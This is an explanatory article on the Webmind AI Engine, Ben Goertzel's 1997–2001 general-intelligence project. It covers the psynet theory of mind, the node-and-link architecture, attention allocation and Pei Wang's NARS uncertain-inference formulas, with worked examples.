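# The Webmind AI Engine: design, theory and state of completion

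## The theory of mind behind the Webmind AI Engine

The Webmind AI Engine was a computer program that its builders hoped would reach general intelligence, the ability to deal with many kinds of problem rather than just one, such as chess. Ben Goertzel, a former professor of mathematics, psychology and computer science, developed it from 1997 to 2001 with colleagues at his New York company Intelligenesis, later renamed Webmind Inc. In *The Webmind AI Engine*, Goertzel (2001) put the team's peak size at 50 scientists and engineers on four continents. The team started from the psynet model ("psy" for mind, "net" for network), a theory Goertzel had worked out in four books before the company existed. According to the model, a mind is a self-organizing system of agents that recognize patterns in one another and transform and create one another, and such a system can arise in a computer as well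 as in a brain.

### Two definitions of intelligence

Goertzel began the project by defining intelligence as "the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment". This definition covers only behavior, not how a system produces it. He rejected the Turing test as a practical guide. The test requires a program to pass for a human in a typed conversation, and he saw no point in making the AI Engine imitate a human when it had no human body.

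The definition builds on a phrase that Goertzel (1993) borrowed in *The Structure of Intelligence* from a 1975 book on robots by Winkless and Browning, who described intelligence as the ability to behave appropriately under unpredictable conditions. A rat crossing New York does rather well by this standard, while a chess program does badly because it deals only with arrangements of a few well-defined pieces. To make the phrase precise, Goertzel modeled the system and its environment as two computers, where the next state of each depends on the present state of both. A function A scores how appropriate the system's state is to its situation. Intelligence is then, roughly, how well the system maximizes A in unpredictable environments, multiplied by how hard A is to maximize, for whichever A gives the largest product. Multiplying by difficulty prevents a system from counting as intelligent for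 meeting a goal that any action would satisfy. Goertzel conceded in the same chapter that he knew no way to estimate any actual entity's intelligence by this definition.

"Unpredictable" also needs a limit, because if the past gave no clue to the future, no mind could do anything useful. In *Chaotic Logic*, Goertzel (1994) therefore specified environments that are unpredictable in detail but roughly predictable in structure. For example, nobody can predict the temperature at noon on a day six months away, but anyone can predict that winter will be colder than summer. A system in such an environment copes by finding patterns in the past and betting that some of them will continue, which is why pattern became the central concept of the theory.

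Pei Wang, the company's first paid employee and its director of research, defined intelligence differently, as the ability to work and adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources. He spelled this out as five conditions. The system is finite, with limited computing power and storage. It works in real time, so tasks can arrive at any moment and all have deadlines. It is ampliative, meaning that when no certain conclusion is available, it can make guesses that later evidence may refute. It is open, meaning that new knowledge may have any relation to old knowledge, including contradicting it, as long as the system's language can express it. It is self-organized, rearranging its memory to save time and space on the assumption that the future will resemble the past.

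Goertzel defines intelligence by what a system achieves, while Wang defines it by the conditions the system has to work under. Goertzel connected the two definitions by arguing that any physical system that achieves complex goals in a complex environment must be finite, real-time, ampliative and self-organized. He thought a mathematical proof might be possible but did not attempt one, and the team took the point as clear. He called the AI Engine intelligent in the sense that it could achieve a variety of complex goals on the Internet with finite resources and knowledge. He acknowledged that it was a subjective decision whether those goals were complex enough to justify the word.

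### Pattern, and the four books

In computer science, a standard measure of the complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Random strings are the most complex by this measure, because no program much shorter than the string itself can produce one. Goertzel thought "lack of structure" was a better name for this quantity. In *The Structure of Intelligence*, he set out to measure structure instead, using the concept of pattern, which he defined as a representation of something as something simpler.

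Suppose that running a program y on some data z yields x. Write |x|, |y| and |z| for the complexity of each, and C(y,z) for the effort of the computation. The pair (y,z) is a pattern in x if its total cost comes to less than |x|, and its intensity is the proportion saved:

intensity of (y,z) in x = ( |x| − [ a|y| + b|z| + c·C(y,z) ] ) / |x|

The constants a, b and c set how heavily each cost counts. Intensity is positive for every pattern and never exceeds 1.

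One example from the book is the string 1000110001100011000110001, which is 10001 repeated five times. It has 25 digits. An instruction to replace every 1 with 10001 takes 11 symbols in Goertzel's notation, and the data, 11111, take five. With a and b set to 1 and effort ignored, the intensity is (25 − 16)/25, or 0.36. If the five replacements count as five units of effort, the intensity drops to 4/25, or 0.16, so the pattern is weaker but still present.

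Goertzel used his definition of pattern to define the structure of a thing as the set of all patterns in it, and a mind as the structure of an intelligent system, "made of patterns rather than particles". He took that structure to be the master network, the forerunner of the psynet model. It had a memory that stores each item near others of similar structure and a hierarchy for perception and movement, with induction, deduction and analogy carrying information between them. In the introduction to *The Structure of Intelligence* he proposed that this structure is necessary and sufficient for intelligence. But he noted that a network of unlimited size could be intelligent with a much simpler design, though far less efficiently. The argument that a mind needs every part of the master network therefore has to rely on physical limits to how small and how fast any machine can be, and he offered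 it as a hypothesis.

*The Evolving Mind*, also from 1993, added natural selection. "Survival of the fittest" is empty if fitness just means survival, so Goertzel looked for an independent measure of fitness. *From Complexity to Creativity* (Goertzel, 1997) restates his argument that part of an organism's fitness lies in the patterns that appear only when one considers the organism and its environment together. Camouflage is the simplest example, because the animal repeats the look of its surroundings and repetition is a pattern. In a mind, an idea's environment is its neighbors in memory. An idea that forms many patterns with its neighbors tends to stay where it is, while the memory moves poorly fitting ideas elsewhere. In that sense, ideas evolve by natural selection. The argument depends on the assumption that memory keeps rearranging itself to bring related items together, from which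 the conclusion follows almost immediately.

In *Chaotic Logic*, Goertzel combined the associative memory and the control hierarchy into one structure, the dual network, and applied the theory to belief systems. *From Complexity to Creativity* presented the whole theory as the "psynet model" and reduced it to five principles. In it Goertzel also made his boldest claim for the model, that a system of agents with the dual network structure is necessary and sufficient for mind. He acknowledged that this claim assumes the dual network can keep re-creating itself out of the agents' ordinary activity.

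### The model in eight claims

By April 2001 the five principles had grown to eight claims, which added attention, reasoning and the self. Goertzel called the agents "magicians" in the 1997 book and "actors" in 2001, but the idea was the same.

The theory's first claim is that a mind is a system of agents able to transform, create and destroy other agents. Computer scientists already used "actor" for a unit of software that responds to messages by sending messages, changing its own behavior or creating new actors. Goertzel wanted agents that could also destroy themselves and carry on complex activity without receiving a message. He thought a single agent might have a little intelligence of its own, but that most of a mind's intelligence lay in the relations among agents.

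The second claim is that many of these agents act by recognizing patterns in the world or in other agents, while the rest operate directly on their surroundings. The definition of pattern requires transformation because, for B to represent A, something has to turn B back into A, and something else has to judge that B is simpler than A. Both steps depend on who or what performs them, so pattern is subjective, and so is any intelligence measured by it. Dolphins, for example, may do poorly at goals that people find meaningful but well at their own. Goertzel concluded that his definition of intelligence was useful only for comparing entities of a similar kind.

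The third claim is that agents pass attention to related agents. Attention is an agent's license to act, which in the software means a share of processor time. Goertzel took this idea from the American philosopher Charles S. Peirce, who declared near the end of the nineteenth century that there is only one law of mind: "ideas tend to spread continuously and to affect certain others" that stand in a special relation to them. Peirce added that ideas lose force and gain generality as they spread. Goertzel restated the law as a memory in which each idea is an agent that continually acts on the ideas associated with it. Neurons in an artificial neural network similarly pass activation to their neighbors, but Goertzel adopted the rule for its psychological importance, not because it resembled the brain.

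The rule works only if "related" has a definite meaning. Goertzel defined the meaning of an entity A, written m(A), as the set of patterns associated with it: patterns in A, patterns that emerge when A combines with something else, and things that occurred close to A in space and time. He then gave three measures of how much meaning two entities share. Suppose concept A has 4 patterns and concept B has 5, with 3 in common, and 2 new patterns appear when A and B combine to form A#B. Between them, A and B have 4 + 5 − 3 = 6 different patterns.

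| Shared meaning | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | [m(A) ∩ m(B)] / [m(A) ∪ m(B)] | 3/6 |
| Asymmetric | m(A) / [m(A) ∪ m(B)] | 4/6 |
| Emergent | [m(A#B) − m(A) − m(B)] / [m(A) ∪ m(B)] | 2/6 |

The minus signs subtract sets of patterns, not numbers. Goertzel's sets were fuzzy, with patterns belonging to them by degrees, and the whole numbers here only keep the arithmetic simple. The asymmetric formula changes when A and B trade places, giving 5/6, as an asymmetric measure should, but it is odd because it leaves out the overlap. Two concepts with 4 and 5 patterns and nothing in common would still score 4/9. If the aim was to measure how much of A's meaning B also has, 3/4 would be the natural answer. This matters a little because Goertzel used asymmetric sharing to define both hierarchy and the self.

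The fourth claim is that thoughts, feelings and other mental entities are systems of agents that reinforce and produce themselves, and that are to some extent useful for the goals of the whole. Suppose agents a and b together produce c, b and c produce a, and a and c produce b. Each agent may perish quickly, but the other two produce it again, so the trio outlasts its members. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this kind of self-production autopoiesis. Goertzel used it to explain how a thought can persist after whatever prompted it has gone. A belief may survive because it helps the organism reach its goals, or simply because its parts keep regenerating one another. He suspected that many irrational belief systems survive mainly in the second way. Some sensible ones also survive this way for a time, before they prove useful. He admitted that the theory clarified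 the problem of telling good belief systems from poor ones but did not solve it.

An attractor is a state or cycle into which a changing system tends to settle. Goertzel's fifth claim is that self-producing systems of agents act as attractors and build up into larger ones, which he called meta-attractors. This claim is the least specific of the eight, amounting to an expectation that order will appear at many scales. The sixth claim concerns the form that order takes.

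That form is the dual network, a hierarchy of categories aligned with a web of associations among the same items. In *Chaotic Logic*, Goertzel explained it using the example of a large library. The books are divided into disciplines, sub-disciplines and so on, with related subjects near each other at every level. Each discipline has a head librarian, each smaller division has an assistant, and each division below that has an assistant to the assistant, so the chain of command matches the arrangement of the subjects. In a mind, the same connections have to serve both control and association, so things connected for control are mostly also connected by similarity. This is possible only if the memory consists of clusters within clusters, which Goertzel called a fractal structure.

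The seventh claim introduces forgetting, which is necessary because of Wang's condition of finiteness. Agents that keep finding patterns, and keep creating new agents to embody them, soon fill any memory. A mind therefore has to forget, and it does best to forget strategically, dropping the least intense patterns first. Creating agents and discarding the useless ones is again evolution by natural selection, which Goertzel saw as the creative force working against the conservative force of self-production.

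Forgetting often leaves a mind with a generalization but not the evidence for it. A mind may remember that "birds fly" but forget nearly all the particular birds it saw flying. Goertzel considered a pattern grounded to the extent that the mind still contains things in which it is a pattern, so "birds fly" becomes less grounded as those memories are lost. Suppose the mind then has to decide whether birds can fall. If it remembers a falling bird, it has its answer. Otherwise, it must combine "birds fly" with "flying objects can fall". Goertzel called this process reasoning, and described it as a set of transformations that produce incompletely grounded patterns from others.

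This derivation covers only part of what people call reasoning. No number of remembered cases could prove a statement about all whole numbers, for example. Goertzel noted in 2001 that forgetting is only one source of ungrounded concepts. Generalization is another, since it ignores particular cases even when they are still in memory. Learning from others is a third, because what one is told rests on someone else's experience. In his account, syntax carries knowledge from well-grounded patterns to poorly grounded ones.

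The same shortage of space affects perception, where it is more urgent because a mind soon loses most of what it perceives. The mind therefore needs a place to examine a few recent items in as many ways as possible before they are gone. This short-term memory has to be small because the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of items. Seven items form 127 groups, and twenty form more than a million. Goertzel thought this explained why human short-term memory holds about seven things.

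The eighth claim is that a mind's self consists of agents whose goal is to recognize the whole mind as a pattern. By the mind's own reasoning, little would change if such a pattern replaced it. A self is poorly grounded because it summarizes a past that the mind has mostly forgotten. A mind therefore needs reasoning, and something like language, before it can have much of a self. Goertzel held that a mind could form a self alone but would find it vastly easier among similar minds, because it could observe their structure and hear how they judged it.

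### What the theory left open

Goertzel tried for years to turn these ideas into a rigorous mathematical theory of mind. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) says that he failed: "Either I, or modern mathematics, just wasn't up to it." The parts with formulas, especially pattern, are exact enough to calculate with in small cases, but the most important claims, about attractors and the dual network, were never made that exact. In 1993 Goertzel regretted that he could not design a single experiment to show whether the master network was even a sensible idea. He hoped instead that various kinds of evidence would add up, as they had for evolution.

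Goertzel changed his position on consciousness, which affected whether he thought software could have a mind at all. In his 1993 book he argued that an ordinary computer can never be conscious, though a quantum computer might be. By 2001 he distinguished two kinds of consciousness. Structured consciousness, which includes self-observation and choice, was a matter of design, and one could test whether the design was useful. He thought raw consciousness, the bare feel of experience, was present in everything to a small degree, so software would have it without being designed for it. He granted that nobody could test this idea about raw consciousness.

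The model gave engineers little guidance. It called for agents that act on one another, attention that follows shared meaning, a rich supply of perceptions, a means of reasoning and a community of similar minds. In *WebMind*, a white paper for business readers, Goertzel claimed that no earlier AI system met these criteria, but the paper also describes the model as "too abstract to lead directly to any particular software program". Goertzel said more bluntly in April 2001 that the theory had shown him how not to build a thinking machine and had pointed him in the right general direction.

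He first tried to build one from the theory in 1994. He wrote a prototype in Haskell, a programming language he found beautiful and fantastically inefficient, and by his own account it did little except make the computer run out of memory. The result is little evidence for or against the theory, but it shows how far a population of agents that create other agents could outgrow a computer of the time. Strategic forgetting was supposed to contain this explosive growth.

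Supercomputers did not make the idea workable either. *Webmind's Digital Environment*, an unpublished manuscript by Ben and Ted Goertzel, describes a Cray machine at the University of Nevada whose processors all had to do the same thing at the same time, which suited mathematics better than modelling a mind. The processors of the Connection Machine, which Ben Goertzel could use while working in Australia, ran independently, but the machine was awkward to program and he had no money to hire programmers. He went on writing books and applying for grants. The spread of cheap networked computers changed his plans, because it looked to him like the model's picture of many different agents giving rise to a whole. In April 1997 he began again in Java, a language suited to networks, and this time he started by defining a particular set of agents and what each could do.

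## The network of nodes, links and mobile agents

One way to turn the psynet model into a program is to fill a computer's memory with simple agents that transform one another, feed them data, reward them for useful work and wait for a mind to evolve. Goertzel tried this with a prototype in 1994, and a collaborator failed with another version in 1997. In his white paper of about 1998, Goertzel argued that this approach conflates three processes that are separate in biology: the evolution of a species, the growth of an embryo, and learning. A baby does not have to evolve a brain before it can learn. The company's engineers therefore designed the kinds of agent by hand, and the program used its data to determine how to connect them.

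The design went through two main versions. A chapter of *Wild Computing* (Goertzel, 1999) describes the earlier one. The white paper also describes it, but omits the finer details because the company treated them as trade secrets. By April 2001 the nodes and links remained, but their arrangement had changed a good deal.

### Nodes, links and halos

A node is a persistent agent that stands for something, such as a news article, a series of share prices or a concept. In the 1998 design, a node could hold raw data, a table of links to other nodes, and a record of how much attention it was receiving and how quickly its importance should fade. It could also hold operations that turned a node into another node and operations that turned a node into a number. Recognizing a pattern takes both, because the first kind rebuilds one thing from another and the second measures how simple each is.

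A link is also an agent. It records a relation between nodes, along with the relation's strength and uncertainty. Similarity links represent symmetric sharing of meaning. Inheritance links represent asymmetric sharing, where one thing can stand in for another, as "big cat" can for "cat". Some links join more than two nodes. Given the phrase "big cat", for example, the language routines would create a three-way link among the nodes for "big", "cat" and "big cat".

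The theory defines an entity's meaning as a set of patterns that no program could compute in full, so in the software a node's meaning was, in effect, its link table. This made meaning easy to look up but limited it to the relations the program had found so far.

Goertzel expected the links to form a dual network automatically. The program would form categories from groups of similar nodes and then link similar categories to one another, so the hierarchy and the web of associations would match. This is plausible for categories the program formed itself, but it also took inheritance links from the sentences it read, and those might not match its own similarity links. Goertzel relied on each node's continuing search for new links to make the two structures match.

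Each node also had a "halo", a record of distant nodes whose activity was associated with its own. The halo captured relations that no single link represented. For example, the nodes for "mortgage" and "interest rate" might have no link between them, but activating either one might activate the nodes for the same banks and housing reports. By 2001 the team was using this idea to treat two items as similar if the whole network reacted to them in similar ways. Such associations were less precise than logical inference and served mainly to suggest where to apply it.

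### How wanderers built links

Mobile agents called wanderers made most of these links. In the 1998 design, a node sent out wanderers, which followed links between nodes, partly at random, and moved toward the areas with the most relevant nodes. At each node, a wanderer compared that node with its home node and built a link if it found a relation. If the two nodes together formed a pattern that neither had alone, the wanderer could create a new node for that pattern. It evaluated relations and patterns relative to its home node, which was how the software allowed for Goertzel's claim that pattern is subjective.

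The program searched this way because a large network had too many nodes to compare every pair. According to Goertzel and Goertzel, a running Webmind had anywhere from dozens to millions of nodes of each type. A million nodes form about 500 billion pairs. But a wanderer that followed existing links was most likely to find relations close to the ones already in the network. Moving partly at random gave it some chance of finding others.

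By 2001 the process had become more systematic. It selected pairs of nodes and compared their existing links to build links of other types. For instance, two nodes that inherited from many of the same categories could gain a similarity link. Wanderers also linked things that tended to occur together in time, using a version of the psychologist Donald Hebb's rule that connections strengthen between units that are active together. A separate agent, the stimulus, carried attention between nodes and links.

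### Between neurons and logic

Goertzel chose nodes as the basic unit to fill a gap he saw between the two main traditions in AI. Neural networks imitate the brain's cells, but a single cell usually has no particular meaning. Logic programs work with meaningful symbols, but leave out the physical process that produces them. Neither tradition explained how the activity of a neural network could give rise to grammar, logic or a self. A node was supposed to be about as large as a neuronal group, which in the biologist Gerald Edelman's theory of the brain is a group of many neurons that carries out a specific function. The comparison was loose, because a node could contain a small neural network, a program or even a polynomial. The contents could vary this much because the psynet model concerns only how nodes act on one another.

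In 2001 Goertzel reported that some people found the AI Engine too symbolic and wanted something closer to a neural network. He replied that it already contained networks of small procedures that learned their connections and evolved. The basic elements of these networks were Boolean operators such as AND and OR instead of units that fire above a threshold, but he thought the difference was minor. His reply is fair about what the two kinds of network can represent, but it does not show that they learn equally well. He also reported that specialists in fields such as grammar or reasoning about time told him general learning methods would always do worse than their own techniques. Goertzel worried that further specialization would make the system brittle, and he wanted it to learn concepts such as time and cause from experience.

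Even so, he built a great deal into the AI Engine, including fixed routines for jobs such as finding the dates in a file of numbers. The human brain similarly has fixed circuits for detecting lines in an image, which saves its more flexible parts for harder problems. He also added specialized node types above these routines. A TextNode represented a document, a DataNode a series of numbers, and a TimeSet a collection of items spread over time. To study the stock market, the program could use a DataNode for the Dow Jones index, a TimeSet for several years of market news, and a ConceptNode for an idea that connected the two.

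Goertzel mixed specialized and general nodes because he thought a system with only specialized nodes would be too rigid for the real world, while one with only general nodes would struggle to get started. His rule was to build in only shortcuts that the system could eventually have learned for itself. Nobody could check whether a shortcut met this rule until the learning worked. The number of types grew from several dozen in the late 1990s to about 100 node types and a dozen link types in 2001. In the white paper, Goertzel called the interplay between different node types "in some sense the hardest part" of engineering a mind.

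### Java, pods and lobes

The network fitted the Java programming language well. A Java programmer writes a class, which describes a kind of thing, and the running program creates as many objects of that class as it needs. Each node type was a class, and each node was an object with its own data and procedures for acting on that data. Java also automatically frees the memory of objects a program has stopped using, which was very convenient because the system was always creating and discarding agents. The same code could run on different kinds of computer, and nodes on different machines could exchange messages fairly easily.

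In the company's own tests, programs in C++, the main alternative to Java, ran about 2.5 times as fast, though Goertzel expected better compilers and a special Java chip to narrow the gap. Goertzel and Goertzel admitted that Java was also imperfect at switching a processor between many tasks. A large Webmind could contain hundreds of millions of objects, but the company's usual machines had only four processors. Nearly all the agents were therefore waiting for a turn at any given moment, although the theory treats them as always active.

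The 1998 layout was largely a way of organizing those turns. It divided the nodes on each machine into groups called pods, with separate pods for text, numerical data, language, queries, the system's model of itself and short-term memory. Each pod ran on a single processor, and its threads, or streams of instructions, cycled through its agents and let each one do a small piece of work. To reach a node in another pod, a node sent its request through the managers of both pods. The pods on one machine formed a lobe, and lobes on several machines, connected by fast cable, formed a single mind called a Psynet. Nodes could move between machines when that was more efficient.

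Goertzel drew the boundary of an individual mind where the connections became slow. A company's internal network was fast enough for its machines to share a train of thought, but the Internet was not. Webminds at different companies would therefore form a society, asking one another questions and sending agents to visit. Each would keep FriendNodes, which represented the other Webminds and helped it decide which ones to ask. Goertzel expected the boundary to move as the Internet became faster, until one mind could perhaps span the world.

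### The attention cycle

Because there were far more agents than processors, the program had to choose which agents should act. In the 1998 design, each node had a number called its "heat" for its current importance, and hot nodes got priority. Links also had an importance value, which determined how readily the program would forget them. The 2001 design updated the importance of nodes and links in a repeating cycle.

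The cycle began when something such as a new document or a question activated a node. The node passed some of its activation along its links to related nodes, much as Peirce's law of mind describes. The program used a threshold, borrowed from neural networks, to avoid wasting time on very weak activation. It then recalculated each item's importance from its activation, its relation to the system's current goals, and how much the system had recently gained from thinking about it. The team called this last quantity *Vorzeituberlegungsnutzen*. Important items got more processor time, which they could use to pass on activation, form links or take part in reasoning. Finally, the program deleted the least important nodes and links to make room for new ones.

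Such a cycle can easily reinforce itself, because a node with more processor time forms more links, which bring it more activation and make it more important. Considering recent usefulness should counter this, since a node that is busy but produces nothing of value will lose importance. The 1998 design also had a mechanism for adjusting the system's settings to keep it stable. Whether these safeguards were strong enough would depend on the exact settings, which the team had to find by experiment.

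### Following a query

The system used the same network to answer questions. If a trader asked the 1998 version about trouble in Asian banks, the program would first create a QueryNode for the request. If the trader had typed a full sentence, the language routines would also turn its words and grammar into nodes and links. A UserNode, which stored what the system knew about the trader, could help with ambiguous words such as "Java", which might mean the island to one person and the programming language to another.

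The program then treated the query much like a new document. It used its general categories to find a suitable place for the QueryNode in the network. The QueryNode then sent out wanderers to build links to related nodes. Activation spread along those links to nodes for banks, countries and news reports, and from there to their neighbors. After a set time, the program collected the nodes that this query had activated most and returned them as the answer. It could measure its success by asking the trader, or by counting how often the trader had to rephrase the question.

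A busy system would have to answer many questions at once, and the activation from different questions could easily mix. In the white paper, Goertzel claimed that a proprietary technique called "parallel thought processes" could keep hundreds or thousands of trains of thought separate, but he did not explain how it worked.

Ordinary search engines of the time mostly matched the words in a query with the words in documents. In Webmind, a document's relevance also depended on links that the network had built through its own earlier activity, so a search could find a useful document that shared no words with the query. But the same query could get different answers on different days, and an engineer explaining a bad answer might have to trace the history of much of the network.

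### The 2001 layout

By 2001, the general machinery for running agents and passing messages among them had become a separate layer, called the Mind OS by analogy with a computer's operating system. Most of the components above it were cognitive cores, each with its own mixture of nodes, links and thinking processes. Goertzel explained that perception, creative thought, careful reasoning and planning each need a different mixture. He compared the components to regions of the brain, which all use neurons but arrange them differently.

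Goertzel described the main components of this layout, including two servers for schemas, the small programs the system uses to act, perceive or think.

| Component | What it held or did |
|---|---|
| Attentional focus | Held all types of node and link, and ran the most intensive mixture of processes |
| Short-term memory | Held recent perceptions and actions, planned actions and related concepts |
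| MindDB | Stored every node and link the system had ever had, without processing them |
| Attention allocation server | Spread activation and updated importance |
| Dynamics server | Ran simple processes, such as forming associations, on a large share of the stored nodes |
| Relation miner | Searched the MindDB for structures that occurred often |
| Higher-order inference server | Reasoned about relations among relations, including those the miner found |
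| Two schema servers | One ran existing schemas and the other learned new ones |
| Context formation server | Grouped perceptions and actions into meaningful situations |

The attention allocation server connected the MindDB, a large, inactive store, with the small, busy parts of the system. When an item in the MindDB became important, the server moved it into the attentional focus. If the item was relevant to the current situation, it could go into short-term memory instead.

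The psynet model requires a mind to forget, but the MindDB kept everything. Deleting a node from a cognitive core would therefore free working memory and processor time without necessarily losing the node for good. This arrangement shifted some of the burden to the attention allocation server, which had to hold a large share of the nodes and links in the MindDB. Its work would grow for as long as the system continued to learn.

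### Webworld

Some tasks needed far more computing power than the company had. Goertzel estimated in 2001 that a few dozen powerful PCs could handle everything except learning new schemas and processing conversation in real time. He thought real-time conversation would probably need a supercomputer. Schema learning could run slowly in the background, and the team had a sister system called Webworld for this.

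Webworld would spread such work over thousands or millions of ordinary computers. Each would run a lightweight lobe that needed only one processor, a modest amount of memory and perhaps a slow Internet connection. An AI Engine would send the lobes problems that were not urgent and needed little data, and the lobes would exchange agents and messages with it and with one another. Computing power would grow as more people downloaded the software. Goertzel compared Webworld with SETI@home, which used volunteers' computers to search radio signals for signs of alien life, but considered Webworld more complex and powerful.

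Schema learning may have been harder to distribute than that comparison suggests. A volunteer's computer can search one piece of radio signal without the rest, but the AI Engine often had to reason from its existing knowledge to judge whether a new schema would help with a goal. Each Webworld lobe would need either a copy of the relevant knowledge or frequent contact with the main system, and both are difficult on a small machine with a slow connection.

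### Where the design strained

Different types of link calculated their weights in different ways, which caused a problem for the attention cycle because activation had to flow through all of them. Suppose that a typical similarity link has a weight of 0.8 and a typical link between events close in time has a weight of 0.1. If the program passes on activation in proportion to weight, the similarity link will get eight times as much attention, even if the two relations are equally informative. The team had to adjust the weights to divide attention fairly among the types of link, and found this difficult.

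Goertzel explained that the team had made the software extremely general so that it could try out many kinds of thinking process on the same nodes and links. This made experiments easier, but it used too much time and memory for the team to test all the processes under realistic conditions or in interesting combinations. Some of this overhead probably came from the nodes themselves, since a general-purpose node has to carry link tables and attention records whether or not a task needs them. The 2001 design already used specialized servers to imitate the behavior of certain nodes and links more efficiently, and Goertzel planned to replace many of the general structures with ones built for particular processes.

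## Reasoning, evolutionary learning and teaching

The AI Engine stored ideas in nodes and links, but it also needed ways to produce new ideas and judge which to keep. Goertzel explained that processes resembling neural networks found loose associations to guide reasoning, while methods resembling evolution formed new concepts, which reasoning then evaluated. The earliest version had relied more on the neural methods. In 1999 the team began to use simulated evolution extensively, along with many ideas from Pei Wang's reasoning system, and moved away from the brain as a model for the details.

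### Inference over uncertain links

Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) is a logic designed for the shortage of knowledge and resources in his definition of intelligence. In *From Inheritance Relation to Non-Axiomatic Logic*, Wang (1994) built it on statements that one thing is a kind of another, written here as S → P, which correspond to the AI Engine's inheritance links. An instance of S is evidence for the statement if it is also an instance of P, and evidence against it otherwise. Similarly, a property of P is evidence for the statement if S shares it, and evidence against it if S lacks it.

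Two numbers summarize the evidence for a relation. The frequency f, which is the relation's strength, is w⁺/w, where w is the total amount of evidence and w⁺ is the positive part. The confidence c is w/(w + k), where k is a constant, normally 1. A program that has seen a single crow, a black one, gives "crows are black" a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. After 10,000 black crows, the frequency is still 1, but the confidence is 0.9999. Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, interpreted confidence as a measure of stability, meaning that the higher it is, the less the next k units of evidence can change the frequency. Confidence does not measure how close the frequency is to a true probability, because a system that is always open to new evidence cannot determine whether a true probability exists.

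Three rules take two statements that share a term M and derive a statement about the other two terms. The first statement has frequency f₁ and confidence c₁, and the second has f₂ and c₂. With k = 1, the formulas are:

| Rule | Premises | Conclusion | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | M → P, S → M | S → P | f₁f₂ / (f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂) | c₁c₂(f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂) |
| Induction | M → P, M → S | S → P | f₁ | f₂c₁c₂ / (f₂c₁c₂ + 1) |
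| Abduction | P → M, S → M | S → P | f₂ | f₁c₁c₂ / (f₁c₁c₂ + 1) |

Wang's *Curriculum Vitae* lists him at the company from April 1998 to April 2001. NARS went through several versions in the 1990s, and Wang (2000), in *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (Version 4.1)*, presented a demonstration program that people could try. But the formulas in the 1994 and 2001 papers are the same, so they almost certainly applied to NARS throughout the Webmind years. The AI Engine's formulas derive from them and may differ in some details.

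Goertzel's example of reasoning was "birds fly, flying objects can fall, so birds can fall". Suppose the program has records of five flying objects, four of which could fall, and of ten birds, nine of which flew. "Flying objects can fall" then has a frequency of 0.8 and a confidence of 5/6, or 0.83. "Birds fly" has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 10/11, or 0.91. By deduction, "birds can fall" gets:

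f = 0.72 / (0.8 + 0.9 − 0.72) = 0.73

c = 0.83 × 0.91 × 0.98 = 0.74

A confidence of 0.74 is equivalent to about 2.9 direct observations, although the premises rest on fifteen. The inference loses much of the weight of the evidence, but it gives the program an answer about something it never observed. If the program later records two birds falling, it can pool the old and new evidence, which Wang called revision. The frequency then rises to 0.84 and the confidence to 0.83. Revision is the only one of these rules that can give a conclusion higher confidence than its premises.

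Induction and abduction are weaker than deduction. With k = 1, neither can give a confidence above 0.5 in a single step, because each uses M as at most one piece of evidence. In an example from Wang, the program is given that swans are birds and that swans swim, each with a confidence of 0.8. By induction it infers that birds swim, with a frequency of 1 but a confidence of only 0.39. Adding the same two facts about penguins raises the confidence to 0.56. Adding doves, which do not swim, lowers the frequency to 0.66 and raises the confidence to 0.66. Wang read this as "Most birds are swimmers", which is a fair summary of the three kinds of bird in the example, though most birds do not swim.

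Abduction compares properties instead of instances. Birds fly and penguins do not, so abduction gives evidence against penguins being birds. When the program combines this evidence with its input, the frequency of "penguins are birds" falls from 1 to 0.86. Wang meant by this that penguins are birds but not typical ones, not that 86% of penguins are birds. Inheritance links could therefore represent how typical something is, as well as how often a statement holds.

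A program that reasons from its own conclusions can easily count the same evidence twice. If A supports B and B supports A, a little evidence for either could grow into near certainty. NARS keeps a record of where each conclusion came from, and if two records overlap, it takes the more confident conclusion instead of combining the two conclusions. But a full history could grow without limit, so the record has to be short, and some overlaps will go undetected. Double counting would be a serious risk in the AI Engine, which was always deriving new links from old ones.

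To choose between competing answers, NARS combines each answer's frequency f and confidence c into an expectation, c(f − ½) + ½, which is closer to ½ when confidence is low. The choice can depend on the constant k. If one answer has two pieces of evidence, both positive, and another has six, five of them positive, NARS prefers the first when k = 1 and the second when k = 10. Wang called k a "personality parameter" and thought it had no best value in general.

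### Probability, and reasoning about relations

The team also developed a second set of formulas, called Probabilistic Term Logic, based on Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability with new evidence. It kept the form of NARS, in which uncertain links join terms. The team thought Bayesian networks, a common way to use the theorem in AI, were unsuitable for a self-organizing mind. Wang objected to the Bayesian approach more generally because it treats all of a system's beliefs as a single consistent probability distribution. NARS evaluates each statement on its own evidence, so its beliefs can conflict until it has time to revise them.

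The bird example shows how a probabilistic treatment might differ from NARS. If flying birds fall as often as other flying objects, they contribute 0.72 to the probability that a bird can fall. The tenth of birds that do not fly could add anything from 0 to 0.1, so without more information, probability theory gives only a range from 0.72 to 0.82. NARS gives 0.73 immediately because it treats cases that fail both premises as irrelevant. The gap is small here but grows when the premises are weak. By 2001 the team had not yet determined by experiment which formulas worked better in which situations.

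Both systems start with relations between simple terms, but much of what a mind knows concerns relations between relations. For example, if one person gives another a book, the second person then has it. To represent this, the AI Engine needed a link from the relation "gives" to the relation "has". Reasoning with such links is called higher-order inference. For this, the engine used links that pointed to other links, and CompoundRelationNodes, which combined several links in a logical formula with operators such as AND and OR. The formulas for uncertainty were similar to those for simple links. The team thought of higher-order inference as a general way to recognize patterns, and used it in perception and in learning how to act.

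A large network allows far more inferences than any program could make. Goertzel explained that the reasoning process selected important nodes that it had not reasoned about lately. It then used loose associations, such as the one between "mortgage" and "interest rate", to help choose which of them to compare. In the 1998 design, nodes also kept a trail of what they had recently reasoned about, which the company called a train of thought.

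### How evolution proposed new ideas

Reasoning finds new relations among ideas, but it needs a source of ideas. One source was genetic programming, an established technique that evolves small programs. It starts with a random population and scores each program on how well it does a task. It then exchanges parts between pairs of good programs (crossover), makes small random changes (mutation), and repeats the process with the new generation. The AI Engine used the technique to look for causes in numerical data, among other things. Ordinary genetic programming scores a program by running it, but the AI Engine often used reasoning for part of the scoring, estimating from existing knowledge how good a candidate was likely to be.

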